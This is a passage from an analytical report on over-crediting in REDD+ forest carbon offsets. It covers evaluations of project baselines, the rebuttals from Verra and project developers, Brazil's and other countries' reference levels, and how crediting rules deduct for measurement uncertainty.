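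A *synthetic control* is a weighted mix of larger areas whose combined rate of clearing closely followed the project area's before the project started. If the project area was losing 0.5% of its forest a year, the mix might give a weight of one quarter to an area losing 0.2% and three quarters to an area losing 0.6%. Researchers keep the weights fixed and use the mix's later clearing to estimate what would have happened without the project.

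Suppose a project has 10,000 hectares of forest and a baseline that predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares over five years. It loses 100 hectares, so it claims to have saved 900. If the same area of matched land lost 200 hectares, the project really saved 100. The baseline was five times too high, but the claim was nine times too high, because the project's own losses are subtracted from both the baseline and the matched land's losses.

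Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, tested matching on 27 areas that resembled project sites but had no project. They treated each area as if a project had started there in 2011, used matched land to estimate the next ten years of clearing, and compared the estimates with the actual rates. The estimates followed the actual rates fairly closely, scoring 0.85 where 1 is a perfect fit. But the average error was 0.48 percentage points a year, large enough to hide the whole effect of many projects, so results for a single project are much less reliable than totals for dozens. The estimates were also 0.30 points too high on average, which would make real projects look better than they were.

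### What the evaluations found

West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, found that the projects' baselines were consistently higher than deforestation in synthetic controls. Part of the gap arose because the baselines did not account for a decline in deforestation across the Brazilian Amazon in the projects' early years.

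Deforestation had not fallen nearly as much in six other countries, so a national decline could not explain the results there. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked the expected credits of the 18 projects in those countries that had enough data. The developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. Comparison with synthetic controls supported 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, later evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. The science magazine Eos reported that forest preservation backed only 13.2% of the credits in their analysis.

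Swinfield and colleagues combined these three evaluations with two led by the ecologist Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and one of their own. Together the six covered 44 projects certified by Verra, 45% of those producing credits by 2020. Forest disappeared more slowly than on the comparison land in 36 of the projects and faster in the other eight. For the 42 projects with more than one estimate, Swinfield and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval from the disagreement between the estimates. The reduction in forest loss was statistically significant in 12 projects, and the increase was significant in one.

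Most projects therefore seem to have saved some forest, but far less than they claimed. In 32 of the 42, the certified claim was above the upper bound of the confidence interval. Only three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more forest than they claimed.

| Measure of over-crediting | Claimed ÷ independent estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All projects added together | 10.7 | 5.4–26.5 |
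| Average of the projects' own ratios | 4.1 | 2.7–7.0 |

The two figures differ because they weight the projects differently. Swinfield and colleagues got 10.7 by dividing the sum of all claims by the sum of all independent estimates, so projects with large claims count most. They got 4.1 by averaging the projects' individual ratios, which gives a small project the same weight as a large one. They left the eight projects that lost more forest than their comparison land out of this average, because a ratio with a negative estimate has no useful meaning.

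Suppose one project claims to save 100 hectares and saves 50, a second claims 1,000 and saves 100, and a third claims 100 but loses 30 more than its comparison land. The first two have ratios of claimed to actual savings of 2 and 10, which average 6. Across all three, the total claim of 1,200 hectares is 10 times the net saving of 120. In the real data, the ratio falls to about 4.0 without the nine largest issuers.

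The larger figure matters more for the climate and for anyone who buys a broad mix of credits. It implies about 9% of the claimed reductions were real (confidence interval 4% to 19%). At $5 a credit, each additional tonne would have cost about $54. This assumes the projects correctly estimated the carbon in each hectare, since Swinfield and colleagues compared areas of forest rather than tonnes.

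### The industry's reply

Verra and several project developers rejected these findings, objecting among other things that the evaluations had produced conflicting results. In a technical review, Verra pointed to 12 Brazilian projects that two research teams had examined. West and colleagues (2020) found less deforestation or degradation than on comparison land in 33% of them, while Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found less deforestation in 92%.

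The disagreement between studies is a good reason to distrust a verdict on any one project. It is a weaker defence of the projects' claims, because the confidence intervals already reflect that disagreement and most claims still lie above them. But the studies share some maps and methods, so they could also share some errors.

Another objection concerned the maps. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, criticised the 2023 evaluation for relying on Global Forest Change, a worldwide satellite map that misses some clearing and reports some that never happened. If the errors are equally common inside and outside a project, then

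measured saving = true saving × (*d* − *f*)

where *d* is the share of real clearing that the map detects and *f* is the share of standing forest that it wrongly marks as cleared. In one study of drier African countries, *d* was 0.19 and *f* was 0.08. A project there that stopped all clearing would appear to have stopped only 11% of it. In wet tropical forest, the map makers' own figures were 0.83 and 0.002, which would hide about 17% of the saving. Correcting every evaluation by that much would lower the overall ratio from 10.7 to about 9.

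Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors. Correcting them raised the share of credits that the evaluation supported from 6.1% to 9.8%, before adjusting for faulty maps or poor comparison land.

Their criticism of the comparison land is harder to dismiss. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was set up in dense rainforest to stop a logging concession from becoming active. Three of its four comparison areas were mostly savanna, and none was in a logging concession. Even a much better match might not have faced the same threat, since a plan to log one forest does not affect similar land elsewhere. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the over-crediting. According to Swinfield and colleagues, its effect would need to be several times that of the most important measured factor.

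Pauly, Crosse and colleagues (2024) proposed another test in *A holistic approach to assessing REDD+ forest loss baselines*. Some of them worked for project developers and others for Space Intelligence, the company that made one of the two maps they used. They chose comparison land for three Cambodian projects in four ways, ranging from matched pixels to whole provinces, and averaged the results. They called the average, with its margin of error, a "zone of reasonable accuracy", and reported that all three baselines fell within or below it.

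Two of the baselines were below the average, one by more than half. The baseline for the third project, Southern Cardamom, was almost twice the average, at 2.38% of the forest a year against 1.23%. It passed because both figures had wide margins of error, which overlapped by 0.03 percentage points. Southern Cardamom had about two-thirds of the three projects' forest. On the land most like it, the local map showed losses of only 0.22–0.64% a year. Pauly and colleagues argue that this land contained few of the government land concessions that threatened the project, which may be true. But an average over whole provinces, or the whole country, may include much land that is easier to clear, which is the problem that matching is meant to solve.

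Pauly and colleagues also found that Global Forest Change showed only about half as much clearing on the comparison land as the local map. Swinfield and colleagues tested whether a similar fault could explain their results. In 36 projects, they compared the developers' measurements of clearing with those from a European Union map of tropical moist forest. The median was 0.26% a year on the EU map and 0.17% in the developers' measurements. When they counted degraded forest as forest and included only lasting clearing, the difference was no longer significant.

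They could not repeat the test outside the projects, because developers had not reported clearing rates there. They also did not test Global Forest Change, the map used in two of the six evaluations. But the over-crediting doesn't depend on that map. When Swinfield and colleagues compared the claims of 17 projects with matched land using only the EU map, the median claim was still about five times the median estimate.

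### How the baselines came to be too high

Developers set these baselines under four methodologies approved by Verra. Under each, the developer picks a *reference area*, measures past clearing there, forecasts future clearing and assigns some of it to the project. The table draws on *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) and on work by Swinfield and colleagues.

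| Methodology (projects evaluated) | Required similarity of the reference area | Forecast | Project's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM0006 (11) | Generally within 10% of the project's values | Past average or trend, reduced as forest becomes scarce | In proportion to area |
| VM0007 (15) | Generally within 20% | Past average, trend or population growth | Set by a risk map |
| VM0009 (3) | No fixed range | Curve fitted to past clearing | In proportion to area |
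| VM0015 (15) | Generally within 10% | Past average, trend or simulation | Set by a risk map |

A risk map ranks land by how likely people are to clear it. The developer assigns the forecast clearing to the riskiest land first, and the amount that falls inside the project becomes its baseline. Different mapping algorithms can match past clearing equally well and still place very different amounts of forecast clearing inside the project.

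Seventeen projects had published maps of their reference areas. Despite the similarity rules, these areas were significantly easier to reach than the projects and had significantly less forest at the start. One project in Peru had its reference area immediately outside its boundary, but the average travel time was 13.8 hours there and 25.5 hours inside the project. Forest covered 78% of the reference area and 95% of the project. People tend to clear accessible land first, so past clearing in such an area is a poor guide to future clearing in a remote forest.

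The reference areas lost 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% on matched land. With only 17 projects, this difference was not statistically significant. Some of it may also come from changes over time, because Swinfield and colleagues measured the reference areas before the projects started and the matched land afterwards. Historical clearing rates did not differ significantly between the reference areas and the projects either.

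To estimate how much each cause contributed, Swinfield and colleagues started with the independent estimate for these projects and swapped in the developers' inputs one at a time.

| Input changed | Median avoided deforestation (% a year) | Share of the total gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (matched land, EU map) | 0.18 | – |
| Developers' measurements inside the projects | 0.20 | 2% |
| Reference areas in place of matched land | 0.64 | 57% |
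| Reference-area clearing scaled to the developers' maps | 0.35 | −37% |
| Developers' forecasts (the certified claim) | 0.95 | 78% |

The fourth row is an inference. Developers had not reported clearing rates for their reference areas, so Swinfield and colleagues assumed that the developers' maps would show 58% as much clearing there as the EU map, the median ratio inside the projects. Without this assumption, forecasting accounts for about 40% of the gap instead of 78%. Forecasting's share is also what remains after subtracting the other causes, so it includes any causes the researchers overlooked. The total gap was statistically significant, but most of the separate effects were not in such a small sample. Reference areas and forecasting both seem to have mattered, but the data cannot show which mattered more.

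Rau and colleagues also tested three simple forecasts on their 27 areas without projects. The forecasts were much less accurate than matching, scoring between 0.13 and 0.51, and over the full ten years they predicted too little clearing on average. Forecasting therefore does not inherently overestimate clearing, and when developers' forecasts were consistently too high, the likely reason is how the developers chose the sites, data and models.

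Developers had a wide choice of baselines. West, Bomfim and Haya built baselines for four existing projects with all four methodologies. On average, the highest baseline for a project was more than 14 times the lowest. Swinfield and colleagues found that for most projects, another methodology or different settings would have given a more credible figure. In four projects, for example, estimates made with VM0006 were not significantly different from the independent estimates. The certification bodies that approve the methodologies also earn more when developers issue more credits.

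None of this proves that a particular developer cheated. West and colleagues (2023) suggest that some developers may have sincerely expected recent alarming trends to continue, while others may have inflated baselines to sell more credits. Baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years, so even an honest mistake could keep producing credits for years. A developer can also earn credits without exaggerating any figure if it protects a remote forest that few people want to clear and the rules let it use a more accessible area as the reference.

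### One baseline for a whole region

Verra's newer methodology, VM0048, released in November 2023, takes most of these choices away from developers. According to *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary by the carbon credit rating company Calyx Global, a data provider working for Verra estimates future clearing for a whole country, state or province from its past average. The provider then makes a risk map and uses it to divide the total across the region's land, including the land in every project.

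If the provider expects the region to lose 10,000 hectares a year and the map places 1% of that inside a project, the project's baseline is 100 hectares a year. The developer cannot raise it by choosing a different reference area. A larger share for one project leaves less for the rest of the region, so the projects' baselines together cannot exceed the regional forecast.

Early evidence suggests that VM0048 lowers claims considerably, though the size of the reduction varies widely. *Fewer credits, more credibility*, a Bangor University thesis that applied it to past projects in Colombia, found baselines 59% to 94% lower, with an average reduction of 80%. In a preliminary analysis of 15 projects in Brazil, Calyx Global estimated that they would issue about 40% fewer credits. Almost half could lose at least 50% of their credits, while a few would gain some. BeZero, another rating company,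 also expects substantial reductions in four Brazilian states. In *A first look at VM0048*, Brady, Brady and colleagues report that many of the new baselines there are closer to BeZero's estimates.

A project with average over-crediting would need to issue about 76% fewer credits to bring its ratio from 4.1 down to 1, so a 40% cut would not be enough. The Brazilian projects may have been less inflated than average, or the new baselines may still be too high, because they rest on past averages and deforestation has been declining in parts of the Amazon. Developers still choose the figures for carbon per hectare and measure the clearing inside their own projects.

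Some projects have also put off the change. Existing projects must adopt VM0048 at their next verification, but only once the maps for their region have been available for six months. In April 2026, Calyx Global reported that some projects had applied early enough to use their old baselines for another round. Three of five projects then seeking verification in Peru would use the new maps, but probably none of four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia would. Calyx Global notes that some projects could not wait for the maps to be finished, so they were not necessarily trying to avoid a lower baseline.

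Swinfield and colleagues would go further and issue credits only after comparing each project with matched land over the same years. Fires, new trade policies and changes in crop prices would then affect both the project and the matched land, so nobody would have to forecast them. Two of the team have a stake in the idea because they founded Canopy PACT, an initiative that aims to bring such methods into credit markets. Verra has already begun to use similar comparisons for tree planting and improved forest management.

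Under this approach, a developer would not know in advance how much clearing its project would be measured against, which could make it harder to raise money. West and colleagues also warned in 2023 that suitable comparison land may run out during a long project, and that someone could degrade that land to make the project look better.

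## Are national and regional reference levels inflated too?

Researchers could test forest projects against similar land nearby, but they can't test a whole country this way, because a change in national policy affects land everywhere in it. Other countries could serve as a rough comparison, but a new Brazilian law or a fall in crop prices would affect Brazil differently from the rest. The evidence on national and regional levels is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from the levels countries propose, the years they average and the emissions they leave out.

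### Proposals at the permitted maximum

If countries forecast their emissions honestly, some should propose levels below the maximum the payer allows. Chiroleu-Assouline, Poudou and Roussel (2018) reported in *Designing REDD+ contracts to resolve additionality issues* that every level submitted to the World Bank's Carbon Fund was at the maximum. That maximum was the historical average, plus a capped adjustment for countries with much forest and little clearing.

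Their source, the UN-REDD Programme's 2014 review of emerging levels, supports a weaker claim. Two of the eight countries they list, Brazil and Guyana, had not prepared their levels for the Carbon Fund. They also leave out Costa Rica, whose level the review calls conservative. Costa Rica wanted payment only for extending its scheme of payments to landowners, not for the forest that scheme had already saved. The levels were also early drafts that the Carbon Fund had not yet accepted.

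The review describes eight Carbon Fund proposals in detail, and seven of them set their reference levels at the maximum allowed. Chile, Ghana, Mexico, Nepal and Viet Nam used historical averages, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Republic of Congo made the largest adjustment allowed. That adjustment is capped at 0.1% of the carbon stock a year, which let the Republic of Congo add more than 80% to its historical average. Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues mistakenly give the cap as 10% above the historical average.

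Later reference levels from heavily forested countries fit the same pattern. The Republic of Congo's revised adjustment again equalled the cap, and the adjustment in Guyana's 2024 submission to the UN was the same 0.1%.

Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues offer two explanations. The countries may really have expected their emissions to match or exceed the maximum, and joined because they thought they could do better with outside money. Or some of them may have expected lower emissions and taken the highest reward on offer. Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues strongly suspect the second explanation but have no proof of it.

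Another, more mundane explanation is that the Carbon Fund's rules cap most countries' reference levels at the historical average, so an official who simply calculates that average arrives at the maximum without forecasting anything. The UN-REDD Programme attributes the popularity of averages to this rule. However, the rule allows a country to go lower, and the review lists national deforestation as decreasing in Chile, Ghana, Mexico and Viet Nam, so officials there had some reason to expect less clearing than the average implied.

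National trends are only a rough guide to these programmes, which covered parts of countries. In Chile's programme, damage to standing forest caused over twenty times the emissions of clearing, so a fall in clearing would have made little difference to total emissions. Viet Nam chose the only one of its eight regions whose forests had released more carbon than they took up between 2000 and 2010. A payer might also want to start there, since that is where the problem was, but a region picked for its bad record may have had an unusually bad decade. If so, its emissions would probably fall without any help.

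The clustering therefore shows that countries rarely choose a level below the limit, but not how far any of these levels was above business as usual or whether any government knew that it was.

### Brazil's average

Brazil's level for the Amazon is a clearer case, because emissions had already fallen far by the years for which Brazil sought payment. In 2014 Brazil became the first country to submit a reference level to the UN. The level was average annual emissions from 1996 onward, and each update added five more years without dropping the old ones. This gave a level of 1,106 Mt a year for 2006–2010 (the 1996–2005 average) and 908 Mt a year for 2011–2015 (the 1996–2010 average).

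These two averages imply that emissions in 2006–2010 were about 512 Mt a year, less than half the earlier rate. Emissions then fell further. The UN's development agency, UNDP, asked the Green Climate Fund to pay for part of Brazil's results. Its proposal, *REDD+ results-based payments for results achieved by Brazil in the Amazon biome* (2018), gives results of 634 Mt for 2014 and 620 Mt for 2015. Subtracting these from the reference level leaves emissions of about 274 and 288 Mt, less than a third of that level.

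The figures in the proposal make it possible to work out what Brazil could have claimed for the same two years with other averages.

| Years averaged | Reference level (Mt a year) | Result for 2014 and 2015 together (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2010 (used by Brazil) | 908 | 1,255 |
| 2003–2010 | 810 | 1,058 |
| 2006–2010 | 512 | 462 |
| 2011–2013 | 275 | −12 |

Against the three years immediately before, Brazil had no reduction to sell.

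Critics objected to the request before the fund's board voted on it in February 2019. Jutta Kill of the campaign group World Rainforest Movement told a journalist that deforestation could double and Brazil would still qualify (Sax, 2019, *Fears of a dire precedent as Brazil seeks results-based REDD+ payment*). Emissions could even have tripled and still been below 908 Mt.

Kill and others also said that Brazil wanted money for years in which deforestation was rising. Sax reports that the cleared area grew by almost 25% between 2014 and 2015. The emissions in Brazil's proposal rose by only 5%, after falling by about 9% the year before. The rise is probably smaller because the proposal covers a smaller area and uses a different method to date clearing hidden by clouds. Emissions in 2011–2015 look roughly flat, at around 277 Mt a year, so the reductions Brazil was claiming had still taken place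 years earlier.

Daniel Nepstad, who had studied Amazon deforestation for 30 years, defended the level in the same article. He called it scientifically rigorous and said the large gap between the level and emissions reflected Brazil's success. In his view, a lower level would punish the country for reducing deforestation so quickly.

Nepstad and the critics are partly answering different questions. If Brazil had never tightened its protection of the Amazon, emissions might have stayed near 908 Mt, although policy may not explain the whole fall. But a payer who wants additional reductions needs to know what Brazil would have emitted in 2014 and 2015 without REDD+ money. Brazil's main policies were about a decade old by then, and the Green Climate Fund's payment came more than three years after the clearing it was meant to prevent. Norway's earlier payments through the Amazon Fund may have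 helped Brazil keep those policies going, so emissions without REDD+ money could have been somewhat above the measured 281 Mt a year, but it is hard to see how they could have been three times as high.

The board approved the payment, although a second article by Sax (2019) reports that some board members and observers from campaign groups had questioned how the reductions were calculated. The fund had accepted Brazil's level because its rules require only that a level not exceed the average of the reference period, even if that average is no longer a fair guide. The same rules had excluded Papua New Guinea's rising trend line, which was much closer to that country's measured emissions than Brazil's level was to Brazil's emissions.

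There were political reasons to approve it too. Jair Bolsonaro had just become president after promising to weaken forest protection, and Nepstad warned that refusing the money would make him more likely to do so. The board had also drawn criticism in July 2018 for approving no projects.

However, the high level had little effect on the amount paid, because a limit on volume protected the Green Climate Fund from most of the inflation. Brazil offered only 2% of its results, about 25 Mt, and the fund limited each country to 30 Mt over the whole pilot. The fund eventually paid $96.5 million for 18.8 Mt. Any level above about 290 Mt a year would have produced that many tonnes. The payment bought additional reductions only if Brazil would otherwise have emitted more than it did, and that doesn't depend on whether the official level was 908 or 512 Mt.

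Brazil's next reference level shows how much the rule for updating an average can matter. The UNFCCC reports a level of 752 Mt a year, the average for 1996–2015, and a total reduction of 769 Mt below that level for 2016 and 2017. Emissions in those two years therefore averaged about 367 Mt a year, so Brazil recorded a large reduction even though its emissions were 31% higher than in 2014–2015.

The Amazon Fund uses a ten-year average that drops the oldest years at each update. With the same emissions, this method would have given a reference level of just under 400 Mt and a result of about 60 Mt, less than a tenth of what Brazil reported. UN reviewers had assessed the 752 Mt level in 2018. Their questions led Brazil to clarify its submission, but according to the UNFCCC (2018), Brazil did not need to change its approach.

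Indonesia's reference period, which ran from 1990 to 2012, also included the high losses of the late 1990s, allowing it to claim larger reductions than a shorter, later period would have. The Green Climate Fund approved $103.8 million for Indonesia's results in 2014–2016, a payment critics called unjustified, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *Experts Question Truth Of Indonesia’s Claim Of Avoided Deforestation*.

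### Emissions left out of the level

A country's results also depend on which forests and which kinds of clearing it counts. In *Missed carbon emissions from forests*, Nomura, Mitchard and colleagues (2019) compared the forest data behind seven Asia-Pacific countries' reference levels with Global Forest Change, the worldwide satellite map. They applied each country's minimum tree cover and forest size to the map, then calculated the change in forest area between 2000 and 2010 (from 2006 in Cambodia).

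Six of the seven countries reported less forest loss than the satellite map showed, and Sri Lanka reported more. Malaysia and Viet Nam reported that their forests had grown, while the map showed a loss in both.

Some of the differences come from what the countries chose to include. Malaysia's level covers only the management of forests reserved for timber, so clearing elsewhere doesn't affect its results. Indonesia counts natural forest but not plantations, which leaves out about half of the tree-covered area on the satellite map.

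Countries also ignore clearings below a certain size, sometimes because small ones are hard to tell apart from errors in the image. Nepal set its minimum at 2.25 hectares, and almost half of its forest loss was in smaller patches. In the four countries with large minimum sizes, counting all clearings of at least half a hectare would have raised the loss rate by as much as 40%.

Leaving out emissions lowers a reference level rather than inflating it. If the country leaves out the same emissions when it measures results, its payment can end up either higher or lower. Suppose a country clears 100,000 hectares a year, 60,000 in large patches that it counts and 40,000 in small patches that it doesn't. Its level is 60,000 hectares.

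| Later clearing | Large patches (ha) | Small patches (ha) | Reported reduction (ha) | Real change in clearing (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall by a quarter | 45,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | −25,000 |
| Farmers switch to smaller patches | 40,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Large falls, small rises further | 40,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 | +10,000 |

In the first row, the country earns less than it should. In the other two, it earns credits for 20,000 hectares without reducing total clearing. This can happen without deception, for instance if the government stops big plantation companies and smallholders clear land instead. Nomura and colleagues make the same point about small clearings. Leaving them out doesn't directly bias payments in a country's favour, but it can let forest loss continue without a penalty.

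A change of method within the reference period is more likely to push the level up. Cambodia's maps for 2006 and 2010 ignored changes smaller than 25 hectares, while its 2014 map used a threshold of 5 hectares. The finer map picked up more clearing, which could make deforestation appear to speed up more than it did. Cambodia's average loss was 2.9% a year over the whole period but would have been 0.9% if the period had ended in 2010. Not all of this increase came from the maps. Clearing may also have accelerated, and Cambodia said it had dealt with the change in threshold in its quality checks.

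The satellite comparison also has weaknesses. Global Forest Change records the harvest of a timber or rubber plantation as forest loss, even if the owner replants it, and it detects regrowth less well than clearing. These problems could explain much of the gap in Viet Nam, where plantations were expanding, but Nomura and colleagues doubt that they explain Malaysia's steady decline. Edward Mitchard, a member of Nomura's team, later led the critique that faulted the 2023 project evaluation for relying on the same map.

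So the comparison is good evidence that some reference levels miss a large part of a country's forest loss. It provides little evidence about whether the figure for the part they do count is too high, and none about whether clearing has since moved into the uncounted part.

### Reviews of the crediting rules

Two recent independent reviews examined the rules of ART-TREES, the standard for countries and large regions, but not particular reference levels set under them. Schneider and colleagues object to backdating and unchecked plans, which could let a country obtain unearned credits, but they don't measure how often that happens. The ICVCM's condition for its quality label requires evidence of past efforts to reduce emissions, but not a forecast of business as usual, so a heavily forested country could meet that condition and still have a level that is too high.

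### Evidence in the other direction

A historical average can also be too low, as it was in the north of the Republic of Congo. Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues acknowledge this risk for countries that are only beginning to open up their forests.

Brazil was also cautious in one respect, the amount of carbon it assumed a hectare of forest held. Until 2011 the Amazon Fund used 100 tonnes, while published estimates for the Amazon ranged from 130 to 320. The reference level Brazil later submitted to the UN used an average of 151.6 tonnes, so the Amazon Fund's figure gave about a third less credit for each hectare saved than the later one.

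The Carbon Fund selected eighteen countries, but three left and the other fifteen signed payment agreements. The three may have left for reasons other than strict reference levels. But if strict levels did keep countries out, the levels of the countries receiving money could be too high even if those of all forest countries were right on average.

Measurement errors matter less to a payer that supports many programmes. Neeff (2021), in *What is the risk of overestimating emission reductions from forests*, examined reports from the eighteen countries in the Carbon Fund. More than half put the random uncertainty in their historical emissions at 10% to 30%. The uncertainty in a reduction is larger because the reduction is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Neeff calculates that if a country's emissions fall by 30% and the estimates of its emissions are uncertain by 20%, the reduction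 is uncertain by 64%.

These errors partly cancel when a payer adds programmes together. For *n* programmes of similar size with independent errors, the uncertainty in the total is

uncertainty of one programme / √*n*

Sixteen programmes with an uncertainty of 64% each would have a combined uncertainty of 16%. Neeff also considers programmes whose estimates each have a one-in-three chance of being too high. The chance that more than half are too high is about 7% in a group of ten and about 4% in a group of twenty.

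The calculation covers random errors, such as those from measuring a limited number of sample plots, but not systematic errors, which tend to go in the same direction. If every programme had a level of 100, measured emissions of 70 and a true business-as-usual path of 90, each would report a reduction of 30, of which 10 would have happened anyway. A third of the credits would be unearned whether the payer supported one programme or a hundred. Neeff himself says that the risk is negligible for a large portfolio only if systematic errors can be ruled out, which they can't be if countries choose the years, methods and adjustments that suit them.

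### How strong is the case?

There is strong evidence that some important reference levels were far above business as usual. Brazil's level for 2011–2015 was more than three times its emissions, and most of the fall in emissions had happened before the period began. Guyana's level under its agreement with Norway was about nine times its historical rate of clearing.

The evidence of inflation is much weaker for national levels in general. Countries have usually proposed the highest level they could, which suggests a tendency towards inflation but could also come from following the rules. Omitted emissions make results less reliable but don't necessarily raise them. Researchers estimated that certified claims for projects were about ten times too large in total, but the national evidence doesn't support a comparable figure.

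A few large countries can still dominate the total. Brazil reported reducing emissions by 6.1 billion tonnes between 2006 and 2015, equal to about 42% of the reductions that the UNFCCC listed in November 2026 as eligible for payment. The Green Climate Fund bought a tiny share of Brazil's reductions. Anyone who bought all of them would be relying entirely on the assumption that, without REDD+, Brazil would have kept clearing the Amazon at close to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

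## What is gained by paying for less than the full gap below the reference level?

A payer who doubts a reference level can keep the official figure and pay for only part of the gap below it. Most programmes do this in some form.

The earlier example can show how much each kind of cut achieves. A country has a reference level of 10 Mt a year and measures emissions of 8 Mt, so its result is 2 Mt, worth $10 million at $5 a tonne. Because its maps and sample plots are imperfect, the result has a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 3 Mt.

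A margin that wide is realistic. If the level and the measured emissions were each uncertain by 10%, and their errors were unrelated, the margin would be √(1.0² + 0.8²) = 1.28 Mt. An error that raises both figures partly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Yanai, Wayson and colleagues (2020) allowed for this in *Improving uncertainty in forest carbon accounting for REDD+ mitigation efforts* by assuming the errors were partly shared. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the margin to 0.92 Mt.

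Two countries could report these same numbers. One has an accurate level, so all 2 Mt are additional. The other has an inflated level and, as in the earlier example, would have emitted 8.5 Mt anyway, so 1.5 Mt of its credits are unearned.

### Deductions for uncertain measurements

ART-TREES makes the deduction larger as the error range gets wider. Winrock International's *REDD+ Uncertainty Training* gives the formula in version 2.0 of the standard:

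deduction = result × 0.524417 × *H* / 1.645006

Here *H* is half the width of the 90% confidence interval, as a percentage of the estimate. In the example *H* is 50%, so the deduction is 15.9% of the result, or 0.32 Mt, and the country receives credits for 1.68 Mt.

The two constants come from the normal distribution, the bell curve that random errors often follow. The edge of a 90% interval lies 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, so dividing the interval's half-width by 1.645 gives one standard deviation, about 0.61 Mt here. ART subtracts 0.524 standard deviations. The true value has a 70% chance of lying above the resulting figure, which leaves a 30% chance that the country receives too many credits because of random error alone.

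Schneider and colleagues consider this too lenient. They calculate that the scaling removes more than two-thirds of the deduction that other crediting programmes would make, and they want ART to use the 90% or 95% confidence level. Subtracting the full half-width would leave the country with credits for 1 Mt, with only a 5% chance that this is too many.

Their comments were on the 2025 draft of TREES 3.0, and ART released the standard in June 2026. The reduction they describe matches the constants in version 2.0, so the draft apparently kept the formula. Rainforest Foundation US, which campaigned for changes to the standard, lists stronger rules on community consent and benefit sharing among the gains in the new version.

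The World Bank's Carbon Fund uses bands:

| Uncertainty | Deduction |
|---|---|
| 15% or less | none |
| 15–30% | 4% |
| 30–60% | 8% |
| 60–100% | 12% |
| Over 100% | 15% |

The example falls in the 8% band, so the fund would pay for 1.84 Mt. The deduction stops at 15%, so the fund would still pay for 1.7 Mt if the margin of error were 6 Mt, even though nobody could tell whether emissions had fallen at all. The ART formula would deduct about 96% in that case.

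Winrock argues that the cap lets a country with poor data report all its errors without losing anything more. Yanai and colleagues explain that programmes keep paying despite large uncertainties so that countries continue their efforts and report honestly. Some programmes intend the deduction only to encourage better measurement. In the example, narrowing the margin from 50% to 20% of the result would earn the country almost $1 million more a year under the ART formula. ART also lets a country recover earlier deductions if its cumulative uncertainty falls during the crediting period.

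A country can also shrink the deduction by leaving errors out. Yanai and colleagues found that many reported uncertainties were too low to be credible. For a 2019 report to the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, one country ran 10,000 simulations of its emissions, each with slightly different inputs. The middle 90% of the outcomes covered a range of 8.9 Mt a year, but the country reported the uncertainty of the median, which was 0.11 Mt and shrinks as more simulations are run. Another country reported an uncertainty of 1.5% for its reference level after combining 18 forest types whose own uncertainties averaged 19%. It had counted only sampling errors, which partly cancel across forest types, and not errors that affect every type in the same direction.

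Yanai and colleagues could not tell whether countries were responding to the incentive or were confused about the statistics. Confusion is plausible, since the calculations are difficult. But a country that made the 10,000-simulation mistake in the example could report an uncertainty of 0.5% and avoid nearly all of its deduction, worth $1.6 million a year under the ART formula. Countries still often leave out uncertainties. In a 2024 survey by Butler and colleagues, quoted by Winrock, 91% of countries reported the uncertainty of their cleared area, but only 4–14% reported the uncertainty of their carbon estimates.

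### Precise measurements of an inflated level

Even a correctly calculated deduction covers only random error. According to the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's 2020 guidelines on uncertainty analysis, countries should reduce systematic errors separately as far as practical, and make cautious choices where they can't.

If both countries in the example improve their maps and field surveys until the margin of error is negligible, neither faces a deduction. The country with the inflated level then receives the full $10 million, $7.5 million of it for unearned credits. If only the country with the accurate level has poor maps, only that country faces a deduction.

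The percentage deducted can even fall as the level rises. If the country adds 2 Mt to its level for planned plantations and attaches no error range to the addition, its result doubles to 4 Mt while the margin stays at 1 Mt, so *H* falls from 50% to 25%. The ART deduction halves to 8%, and the Carbon Fund's falls to 4%. Both deductions are unchanged in tonnes, so the payer pays for all 2 Mt of the addition.

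Some systematic errors come from the measurements. Foresters estimate a tree's carbon from its diameter with standard equations, and ART excludes the uncertainty in those equations, arguing that it affects both periods alike. Schneider and colleagues reply that the error does not cancel. If the equations overstate the carbon by 10% in both periods, they overstate the reduction by 10% too.

A much larger uncertainty is whether past emissions would have continued. Schneider and colleagues would allow for this by lowering the historical average, based on the size of past changes between five-year periods and a 95% confidence level. If the standard deviation of changes between a country's five-year averages were only 10%, the bottom of the 95% interval around a level of 10 Mt would be 8.04 Mt, and the country in the example would have almost nothing to sell.

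Most countries' clearing is less stable than that. Gamarra and colleagues found an average discrepancy of 69% between five-year periods, though map errors and successful policies may account for part of it. Deducting the full 69% would leave a level of 3.1 Mt. A payer who insisted on 95% confidence in each country's level would pay only for very large reductions or in countries with unusually steady emissions. Neeff warns that discounting each programme separately could understate the emission reductions from forests, though his argument depends on errors cancelling out across programmes.

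### Levels that may not rise, or must fall

The draft of TREES 3.0 recalculates the level every five years and generally does not let it rise. If the country in the example keeps emitting 8 Mt a year, its next level is 8 Mt and it earns nothing more without further cuts. If its emissions rise to 11 Mt, its next level stays at 10 Mt.

Recalculation removes the excess from the inflated level, but only after that country has collected 7.5 Mt of unearned credits over five years, worth $37.5 million. The other country's accurate level also drops to 8 Mt, even though that country would emit 10 Mt if it stopped protecting its forests.

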